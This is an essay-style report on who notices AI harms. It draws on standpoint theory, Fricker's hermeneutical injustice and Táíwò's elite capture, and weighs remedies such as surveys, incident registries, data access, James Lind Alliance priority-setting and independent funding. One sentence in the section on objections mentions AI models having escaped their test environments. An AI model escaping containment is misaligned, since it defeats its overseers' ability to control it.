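The philosopher Helen Longino argues that objectivity belongs to a community rather than to any one social position. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she says an objective community needs four things: places to publish criticism, members who change their minds in response, shared standards to which critics can appeal, and equal intellectual authority, so that arguments succeed on their merits rather than their authors' power. Diversity helps because people from different backgrounds notice one another's assumptions. Her account avoids the bias paradox because everyone can be partial as long as others can correct them.

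Longino's account works better for claims than for omissions. A nurse can object when an economist writes that AI threatens nurses, but a field that has published nothing about ration scans has made no claim to criticize. To notice neglected topics, a research community would have to open its agenda to criticism as well as its results, which is close to what Harding wants.

Some harms are hard to raise because they have no name. Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), discusses Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly groped her. When she applied for unemployment benefits she could give only personal reasons for leaving, and the state turned her down. Women who met to discuss such experiences then settled on the term "sexual harassment". Fricker calls the earlier lack of a term a hermeneutical injustice, meaning that people can't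 make sense of their own experience because those with more power have shaped the shared vocabulary.

A similar gap could hide AI harms. A woman who hears only that the server is down may never learn that she lost a month's food because of face recognition. She won't describe the loss to a reporter as an AI harm, and a researcher who searches the news for terms related to AI won't find her. An interviewer might find her by asking what went wrong at the ration center, without mentioning AI.

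Once researchers decide to listen, they have to choose whom to ask. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò, in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory but thinks people often apply them badly. A freelance journalist named Helen told him she had dropped a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black, and she offered him her notes. Táíwò is a Black professor who did not grow up in the kind of poor, segregated community she had in mind. His parents had entered the United States under a law that favored skilled workers, and their advantages helped him into honors classes and university. He writes that if he had grown up in such a community, he and Helen would probably never have been on the phone.

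Deferring to whoever is in the room therefore tends to favor elites. Táíwò uses the term "elite capture" for control of a group's agenda and resources by its most advantaged members. An AI company that asked its Indian engineers to speak for mothers at ration centers would be making Helen's mistake, and programs that invite affected people into research can repeat it when they choose whom to invite. Earlier Marxist theory had some protection against this. According to *The self undermining of feminist standpoint theory* (2025), the philosopher Georg Lukács tied workers' special standpoint to their having to work or die. A salaried spokesperson isn't in that situation, whatever her background.

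Táíwò prefers what residents did in Flint, Michigan. In 2014, a month after the city changed its water source, they reported discolored tap water with an alarming smell. State officials insisted that it was safe. Residents found scientists with laboratories, handed out sample kits to their neighbors and showed that the official figures on lead were wrong. They knew from living in Flint that something was wrong with the water, but they needed laboratory tests to identify the contaminant and measure it. The example supports cooperation between witnesses and scientists more than it supports either group deferring to the other.

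### Which knowledge counts at work

People who build AI don't always treat personal experience as a reason to act. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) reports on interviews with 75 technologists between 2021 and 2023, including company engineers, academics, open-source developers and activists. Of these, 57 identified as men, 13 as women and four as non-binary, and one declined to say. Most worked in North America or Europe.

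Many of them saw ethics as a chore that delayed the release of new software. The only woman on one engineering team had worked out how to complete the release steps, and her colleagues had left them to her ever since. Another engineer disliked his company's model cards, which are documents that describe what a model is for and where it fails. He objected that two people might fill them in differently. His team was writing software to calculate the answers, and he wasn't sure the process needed a person.

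A woman of color who worked on virtual reality had more trouble getting her concerns heard. Her team's system showed users white hands, and she asked for other skin colors and for controls that people with one hand could use. She cited research on why diversity attracts customers, then described how it felt to see white hands in place of her own. She worried that colleagues would treat her request as a quirk of her identity. They told her that "nobody asked for it" and made the hands gray.

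Widder concludes that the more AI ethics draws its authority from numbers, the less authority lived experience has. His interviews partly support this by showing convincingly how colleagues can dismiss a personal complaint. They don't show how often this happens, because he found participants partly through referrals and asked them different questions. The virtual reality case is also ambiguous, because the engineer's published research failed to persuade her team too, and a lack of demand from paying customers explains both failures.

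A team building a body-scanning app gave more weight to personal experience. Its members scanned themselves, talked about how it felt to have their bodies measured, and added a tutorial to prepare users for a shock. One member credited a shared passion for the customer. This suggests that companies accept lived experience more readily when it helps sell the product. If so, they would be least receptive to the experience of people who are not customers, such as a mother whose government bought the face scanner.

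Numbers can also strengthen a personal complaint. Widder notes that a witness cited Buolamwini and Gebru's error rates to the US Congress, and Buolamwini's story about the mask would probably have been less persuasive without them. He wants researchers to keep measuring, but with "humble technical practices", in which they explain what their numbers can't capture and direct readers to people who know the problem firsthand.

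### A programmer and a clerk

Suppose a programmer says that AI will soon take most office jobs. An office clerk says that new software has cut her hours by a third, and that she spends much of her remaining time correcting its mistakes.

The debunking argument is a reason to discount the popularity of the programmer's forecast, because programmers might make it even if other office jobs were safe. But it doesn't cast doubt on what he has seen on his own team, such as a chatbot doing work that trainees used to do. The clerk's report has no such popularity to discount, and since few clerks publish essays about AI, the lack of similar reports is only weak evidence that her experience is rare.

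Standpoint theorists would expect the clerk to know things her manager doesn't, since she hears his promises about the software and also fixes its mistakes. But such knowledge has limits. In Wylie's example, factory workers in Mexico's export zones know in detail how managers extract more work from them, but they may not know why international investors moved the factory there. The clerk may likewise not know whether clerks in other cities are losing hours. She could begin to find out by comparing notes with them, which is also how she would achieve a standpoint. The programmer has less claim to a disadvantaged position, but he may know better than she does what the next version of the software will be able to do.

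Fricker's work is a reason to ask the clerk about her hours before asking her about AI. If her employer called the cut in her hours a reorganization, she might say in a survey that AI had not affected her, whereas the programmer already has the words for what he fears. Widder's interviews suggest that people at a technology company would also believe him more readily, because he can present his experience as a test score. Táíwò would ask how each of them came to be speaking. A clerk invited to a conference on AI is unlikely to be typical of millions of office workers, and a reporter who deferred to her on everything would still not have heard from the others.

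The programmer and the clerk can both be good witnesses to what is happening in their own workplaces, but neither has special authority on how many jobs will disappear or whether job loss deserves more attention than other harms. Harding and Longino would still disagree about how to study job loss. Harding would begin with the clerk's problems, because a field full of well-paid people is likely to overlook them. Longino could accept a study that began with the programmer's forecast, as long as clerks had a real chance to dispute what it said about their work and the researchers had to answer them.

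## Ways to correct the skew

Editors and funders who want to hear from clerks as well as programmers can change who does the work, what people know about harms, who sets the priorities, or what researchers gain from choosing each topic. These remedies address different causes. For example, hiring different researchers can't make a ministry count the meals that people missed, and a company can still fund only the researchers who suit it even when better data is available.

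### Hiring, grants and local reporters

If people investigate harms close to their own experience, hiring people with different experience should change what a field studies. The direct effect would probably be small, since by the earlier estimate, equal numbers of men and women in AI research would add only about 9% to the work on a harm that women are more likely to study. Newcomers may also influence what their colleagues study, but nobody has measured this in AI. Junior inventors seem to have little say over what their teams work on, so hiring one group leader with a budget may do more than hiring several junior engineers.

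Grants can work faster, because they can go to people who already know a harm well and lack only money. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, point out that data on young people's lives online rarely include adolescents in poorer countries or minorities in rich ones, and attribute part of the gap to where researchers and their funding are. A grant to a team in Jaipur would address both causes. But Black scientists' applications to the NIH often failed because of which institute handled them, so a funder that recruits new applicants must also fund the programs they apply to.

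A reporter's personal experience can decide whether a story runs. Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, interviewed 20 people about British projects in which patients and clinicians rank questions for medical research. Several project leaders had been told that their lists weren't newsworthy. The projects that got mainstream coverage had made contact with reporters who had the condition or had a relative with it. These are a few people's recollections, but they fit premise 3 and suggest that newsrooms with more varied staff would accept a wider range of stories.

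Reporters based outside the main cities might notice harms that national newspapers miss. Report for America, for example, pays part of reporters' salaries in local newsrooms. But in the opioid study, left-leaning local papers did not cover the epidemic more in places where more people were dying of it. Living near a harm is not enough if an editor's politics or routines favor other stories. A cheaper method is to read local papers remotely, as an editor at the AI Incident Database did for Kosovo, though this works only where local papers exist.

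All these measures can also fail in the way Táíwò describes, when the person hired to represent a group has had a much easier life than most of its members.

### Surveys of what people have experienced

Researchers may neglect a harm because nobody has counted it. A survey can count harms that newspapers never reported, but only if the victims know that something happened to them.

The University of Southern California's Neely Center has surveyed American adults about social media since 2023. Its *Social Media Index* (2023) had a nationally representative sample of 1,965. For each service they use, respondents say whether, in the past 28 days, they witnessed or experienced something that affected them negatively. They also say whether they saw content they consider bad for the world, and answer two more questions about useful information and meaningful connections.

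In *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years*, Motyl reports that by January 2025, 33% of X's users and 25% of Facebook's said they had seen content they considered bad for the world. These survey figures don't depend on news coverage or on the companies' cooperation. Motyl's team has presented its work to the European Commission, British and Australian regulators and members of the US Senate, although Motyl doesn't identify any rule that changed as a result. The Neely Center also has an index for AI. In *Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) designed a similar national survey of teenagers for public health monitoring.

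The center's main questions count bad experiences but not their severity, so an insult and a death threat count the same. In a survey of AI harms, asking only about services people use would be a bigger problem. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, so a survey of chatbot users would leave out about half of adults, including any clerk whose employer bought software she never touches. A better survey would sample all adults and ask about lost work, refused payments and wrongful arrests before it mentioned AI.

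Even then, some victims wouldn't know they had been harmed. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* gives the example of people who pay more than others for the same service but can't see what anyone else pays.

### What 2,000 interviews can show

If a harm has affected 0.5% of adults, a random survey of 2,000 adults should find about 10 cases, but chance could easily make it 6 or 15. If the survey finds exactly 10, the 95% interval is about 0.3% to 0.9% (using Wilson's method, which suits small counts). The United States has about 270 million adults, so the number of victims could be between 0.7 million and 2.5 million.

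| True share of adults affected | Expected cases among 2,000 | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 4.1% to 6.0% |
| 0.8% | 16 | 0.5% to 1.3% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 0.3% to 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 0.02 | 0% to 0.2% |

The survey can show that the 5% harm is more common than the others. It can't reliably rank the 0.8% harm above the 0.5% one, because their intervals overlap so much. Researchers would need about 11,000 interviews for an 80% chance of telling those two apart.

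The last row could represent a wrongful arrest that happens to one adult in 100,000. The survey would have a 98% chance of finding no cases, and that result would be compatible with anything from zero to about 500,000 victims nationwide, when the true number would be 2,700. Case records are a better source for harms like this. An average effect can also be close to zero even if some children die. The UK government's *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children* (2026) treats severe harms to individual children, such as sexual exploitation, separately from the average effect on all children.

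Wrong answers can also distort the count. In a survey of 2,000 people, ten of whom were harmed, if 1% of the others report harm because they misread the question or are joking, the survey will record about 20 false cases and put the rate at 1.5% instead of 0.5%. Follow-up interviews can remove many of the false cases, so they are a better use of money than a slightly larger sample.

Oversampling helps if the harm is concentrated in a known group. Suppose 5% of adults receive a certain benefit and 6% of those recipients have suffered the harm, compared with 0.2% of other adults. A random sample of 2,000 adults would include about 100 recipients, about six of whom would have suffered the harm, so the interval for the rate among recipients would be 3% to 12%. If researchers instead interview 1,000 recipients and 1,000 other adults, they should find about 60 cases among the recipients, and the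 interval narrows to between 5% and 8%. They then give each recipient less weight, so that recipients count as 5% of adults in the national estimate.

The national estimate becomes only about a tenth more precise, since cases among other people are still scarce. Oversampling therefore mainly helps researchers learn about a particular group, and they must suspect beforehand that the group is at risk. If they have never heard of the ration scans, they won't think to interview more of the women who depend on rations.

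Surveys can't measure harms that haven't happened yet, however large the sample. Estimating those risks requires expert judgment, which can be useful even when it is rough. Suppose engineers who have studied the electricity grid think the chance of an AI-caused blackout that harms 50 million people is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50. The expected number of victims is then between 50,000 and 1 million. Combining these estimates with the survey's shows that, if the two harms are equally severe, the blackout ranks above the 0.5% harm only if the engineers' highest estimates and the survey's lowest ones are both right.

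### Workers' accounts, incident reports and company data

Princeton researchers have collected workers' own accounts of AI from public forums. For Princeton University's *ECHO*, they gathered 6.5 million posts and 56 million comments from 20 Reddit communities, written between December 2022 and July 2024. A language model picked out personal stories about AI at work, sorted them by type of risk and grouped them into themes. The published table contains 3,137 stories:

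| Group | Lost work | Changed career | Used AI to work better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatives | 773 | 119 | 330 |
| Professionals | 589 | 389 | 482 |
| Educators | 63 | 60 | 332 |

The team used the stories to influence a list of official priorities. In 2024 the European Union asked for comments on a code of practice for general-purpose AI, and its form did not include risks to workers. In *Future-Proof AI Act*, Nagaraj Rao, Zhou and colleagues submitted dozens of quotations and argued that the form should include those risks. One quotation came from a freelance writer who had lost a main client to ChatGPT that day. The method is much cheaper than interviewing people and can pick up a problem before official statistics do.

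But the project drew on communities of writers, artists, actors, lawyers, doctors, nurses, programmers and teachers, and none for office clerks, cashiers or warehouse workers. Collecting workers' stories this way can repeat the tilt toward professionals that Demsas complains about. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit users may not represent all workers and that the model may have made errors. One account listed under job displacement comes from a parent whose daughter's school had moved speech therapy to "an online program", which may not involve AI. The counts also don't measure how common job loss is, because people who lose a client have more reason to post than people whose work is going normally.

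Incident reports could cover harms that victims never post about. The psychologist Amy Orben and the computer scientist J. Nathan Matias proposed a public registry for such reports in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (2025), an article in *Science*. The University of Cambridge compares the idea to existing systems in which people report polluted waterways or car crashes. A voluntary registry will receive the most reports from people with time, internet access and confidence in officials. Orben and Matias also suggest that officials note technology's role in records they already keep, such as those on deaths and domestic violence. That would reach victims who would never look for a registry, though a coroner or police officer would have to recognize the technology's role.

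Mandatory reporting doesn't rely on victims to come forward. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including certain breaches of fundamental rights. But a company can report only what it notices. The firm behind a face scanner may record a failed match without knowing that a woman went home without food as a result. Lawmakers could address this by also requiring the agency that runs the program to report.

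Strauss and colleagues want outside researchers to have access to data on how people use AI products. They call incident databases "piecemeal" and argue that controlled access is increasingly feasible because companies already use software to monitor their models. They also propose safe harbors, which would limit companies' legal liability for what they share. Access would address the lack of data that may explain why universities do so little research on deployed systems.

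Access to company data does little good if the company decides what to leave out. In a current project with the Center for Open Science, Meta gives four research teams data about teenage users, but the teams can't ask what content those teenagers saw. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's own research had found harm from specific content. In one internal study, "eating disorder adjacent" material made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw and 3.3% of what others saw. The outside teams can't check that finding with the data Meta provides. Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose that independent boards decide who gets access, and that researchers analyze sensitive data in secure facilities like those used for census records.

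### Letting patients and the public set priorities

The James Lind Alliance began in Britain in 2003 to give patients, carers and clinicians a say in medical research, which researchers and drug companies had largely controlled. Each of its partnerships covers one subject, such as asthma, and follows eight steps:

1. Patients, carers and clinicians form a steering group.
2. A survey asks what questions research should answer.
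3. The group sorts the replies into a longlist of 40 to 70 questions.
4. The group checks that nobody has already answered them, and a second survey cuts the list to 20 or 30.
5. A workshop ranks the remaining questions and agrees on a top ten.
6. The partnership publishes the top ten and the shortlist.
7. Members try to persuade funders and researchers to take up the questions.
8. They monitor what happens.

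*Setting research priorities for palliative and end-of-life care* (Hudson, Ashcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent partnership that surveyed people about what should be studied. The first survey drew 1,032 responses containing 2,052 suggestions. The organizers removed those outside the project's scope, merged the rest into 79 questions and found that existing reviews had fully answered none of them. After a second survey with 626 responses, 20 people met in London to rank 24 questions and put the needs of people with dementia first.

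Professionals and people with lived experience broadly agreed in the two surveys, but either group alone would have drawn up a different list. People with lived experience ranked the treatment of delirium and agitation eighth, while professionals ranked it 24th. Professionals ranked the question of why patients' care plans go unfulfilled sixth, while people with lived experience ranked it 30th.

The method doesn't reach everyone equally. About 80% of the respondents were women and 89% were white. Nobody at the final workshop was living with a life-limiting illness, and 11 of the 20 participants were professionals. People who are dying may be too ill to travel to London, but their absence meant that others spoke for them.

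The evidence that such partnerships identify neglected questions is stronger than the evidence that they change research. *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) compared the priorities of the first 14 partnerships with clinical trials from the same period. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments in the partnerships' priorities, 37% of those in trials without commercial funding and 86% of those in commercial trials. After an asthma partnership gave high priority to breathing exercises, a funder paid for a trial of them.

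In *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*, Tatum followed up 525 of the alliance's priorities and found that 17% had led to funded research and 45% to follow-up work of any kind. Without a comparison group of similar questions that missed the lists, Tatum could not tell how much of this research would have happened anyway. Questions higher on a list were more likely to get funding, perhaps because funders used the rankings or because the top questions were easier to study.

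Staley and colleagues found that many priorities stall because most are too broad to serve as research questions and because funders have their own missions and reviewers. A partnership on Lyme disease couldn't recruit any clinical researchers to its steering group, and seven years later no British study had addressed its priorities. A funder can avoid some of this by inviting proposals on the partnerships' priorities, as England's National Institute for Health and Care Research did in a *Priority Setting Partnerships rolling funding opportunity*, listed by Health and Care Research Wales.

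Researchers are more likely to study the questions on a list they wrote themselves. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* reports that a research network surveyed its own members in 2015 to set its priorities, and that studies have since addressed most of those priorities. Hudson and colleagues, however, found that published reviews had not fully answered any of the 83 questions from the 2015 palliative care partnership. These measures of success differ, but the contrast suggests that researchers need to take part early for the work to get done. The emergency doctors' network concedes that it made its first list without patients and families, and that the list may have reflected its members' own research plans.

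A partnership on welfare software could bring together claimants and caseworkers. It might find that claimants care less about how accurate face scans are than about whether staff are allowed to hand over food when a scan fails. But the method only ranks questions within a subject, so it couldn't show whether welfare software deserves more research than deepfakes do. Similarly, palliative care received 0.23% of British health research funding in 2022, and no ranking of palliative care questions could show whether that was too little.

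Citizens' panels can compare how much different subjects matter if their organizers let them. Members hear evidence and discuss it before they give an opinion, so their answers are better informed than those in a poll. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* describes workshops on how to regulate AI in health care, which 78 people attended in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff in spring 2026. They put accuracy and oversight ahead of faster adoption. But the organizers had already chosen the subject, so the panel couldn't say that some other use of AI mattered more. A random panel of 78 also has a 68% chance of including no victim of a harm that affects 0.5% of adults (0.995⁷⁸ ≈ 0.68). Organizers can invite victims as witnesses, but only if they already know about the harm.

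Experts can rank rare and future harms in a Delphi exercise. They rate the harms independently, see a summary of everyone's answers and then rate again, which limits the influence of the most senior member. For AI risks, they should estimate the probability, number of victims and severity separately, so that readers can see which estimate causes a disagreement and try their own severity weights. The mathematician Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. But those experts may not be better at judging an event without precedent, and a panel of people who chose to work on AI risk will probably include few who think the risk is small.

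### Disclosure and independent money

The remedy for industry influence is to change incentives. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to prompt authors, reviewers and editors to declare their industry ties. Journals would also keep a shared database of those ties and punish failures to disclose them, with retraction if necessary. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also think reporters should routinely ask scientists whether they have received money or resources from technology companies. These measures would require few resources, and the large number of undisclosed ties in leading journals shows that the present rules don't work.

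Disclosure helps readers judge a paper, but it doesn't change which papers exist. In the earlier example of industrial selection, the field would have tilted just as far toward users if every author had declared every grant.

Independent funding addresses that imbalance. The US government spent $267 million on grants for misinformation research during President Biden's four years in office, whereas Meta reported spending $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024. Most of that $43.8 billion has nothing to do with harm, but even 1% of it would exceed the government's four-year total. Government money is also vulnerable to politics, as the cancellation of NSF grants in 2025 showed. Funders that draw on several governments and foundations would be harder to shut down. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also propose an international panel, modeled on the one for climate change, to review the evidence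 and press companies for data.

How funders distribute money also matters. Crowe and colleagues describe a study of British medical trials from 1980 to 2002. When funders mostly chose among researchers' own proposals, the trials concentrated on drugs, cancer and heart disease. When funders decided what they wanted to know and then invited proposals, the trials covered many more treatments and conditions. The funders differed in other ways, so this is only moderate evidence, but it suggests that a funder can change what a profession studies without changing who belongs to it.

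Orben and Matias propose changing the incentives of companies as well as researchers. They describe a cycle in which companies spend too little on safety research and withhold data, so independent scientists can't produce strong evidence quickly. Governments then struggle to regulate, which gives companies even less reason to do the research.

Their main proposal is "minimum viable evidence", a system in which panels of affected people, members of the public or experts would decide how much evidence of harm is enough to begin testing remedies. If a company obstructed research and kept its own safety tests secret, the panel would require less evidence, so secrecy would no longer protect the company. Scientists would test safer designs while still investigating the harm. The two researchers also want an independent body to rank products by their potential for harm, as happens with chemicals,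 to give companies a reason to develop safer products.

A lower threshold will also produce more false alarms. Mansfield and colleagues warn against acting on weak evidence and cite a South Korean law that barred children under 16 from online games at night for a decade, although research suggested it had no effect. Orben and Matias want to lower the threshold for tests, not for permanent laws, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A six-month trial of the Korean rule in a few cities might have exposed the problem with little disruption. Politicians might, however, treat the start of a test as proof of harm.

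### Objections to steering research

The public's priorities may be as skewed as the experts'. Tech Newsday's *Americans vastly overestimate how toxic social media really is, study finds* describes a survey of 1,090 American adults, who guessed on average that 43% of Reddit users post highly toxic comments. Earlier research put the figure at about 3%. A funder that had asked those people to divide its budget would probably have spent too much on toxic comments.

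However, people were guessing about strangers. They can report more accurately on what has happened to themselves, which is what the Neely Center asks about. The palliative care survey also began with the words "Based on your experiences". Funders can use people's reports of their own lives to estimate how common a harm is and a panel's judgment to decide how bad it is, without asking anyone to guess national rates. This reply is weaker for future harms, which nobody has experienced, though experts may understand the technology better than the public does.

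Another objection is that steering research reduces researchers' autonomy and makes less use of their expertise. The alliance's palliative care survey, for example, excluded people who identified only as researchers. Researchers often know which problems they can solve, and some of the best ideas look useless to everyone else at first. Few members of the public in 2016 would have paid for work on containing an AI model, but that work looks more valuable now that models have escaped their test environments.

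But funders, supervisors and companies that control data already limit researchers' freedom. Public priorities would add one more influence. A funder could apply them to part of its budget and leave the rest for researchers' own ideas. Patients or claimants could also choose the problem and let researchers choose the method.

Researchers lose some of their expertise when they switch problems, and whether switching is still worthwhile depends on how neglected the other problem is. In the example of Chicago and Jaipur, where researchers were split 90 to 10, switching was worthwhile even for someone who worked only half as well on the neglected harm. If the split were 60 to 40, the same researcher would do only three-quarters as much good after switching. Funders should therefore move established specialists only when a harm is severely neglected, and correct smaller gaps through new students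 and new grants.

### Checking whether a remedy worked

A funder should first record what it currently funds. Crowe and colleagues recommend that funders compare their grants with the priorities of the people who will use the research. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent* compared studies with the priorities of patients on or near dialysis and found that only about 20% addressed their top ten. Four of the ten got almost no attention. An AI funder could compare its spending on each harm with several estimates of the harm's magnitude and tractability, and publish the comparison before introducing a remedy.

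To test whether a special program for neglected questions works, a funder would need a comparison group, which studies of the James Lind Alliance have lacked. Suppose 40 questions qualify and the program can afford 20. The funder could choose the 20 by lottery and count the studies on both sets five years later. If nearly as many of the other questions led to research, the program achieved little. People who don't know which questions were chosen should do the counting, because researchers may relabel old projects to fit a new call. The funder should also check whether the program's money came from other neglected harms.

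More research doesn't guarantee less harm, and harm is difficult to track. If a remedy cut the share of adults affected by a harm from 0.5% to 0.25%, the expected number of cases in a survey of 2,000 people would fall from ten to five, a drop that could easily happen by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, the funder would need to survey about 9,400 people before the remedy and another 9,400 after it. Complaints are cheaper to count but can mislead. A new registry makes reporting easier, so reports may rise in its first years even while the harm is falling.
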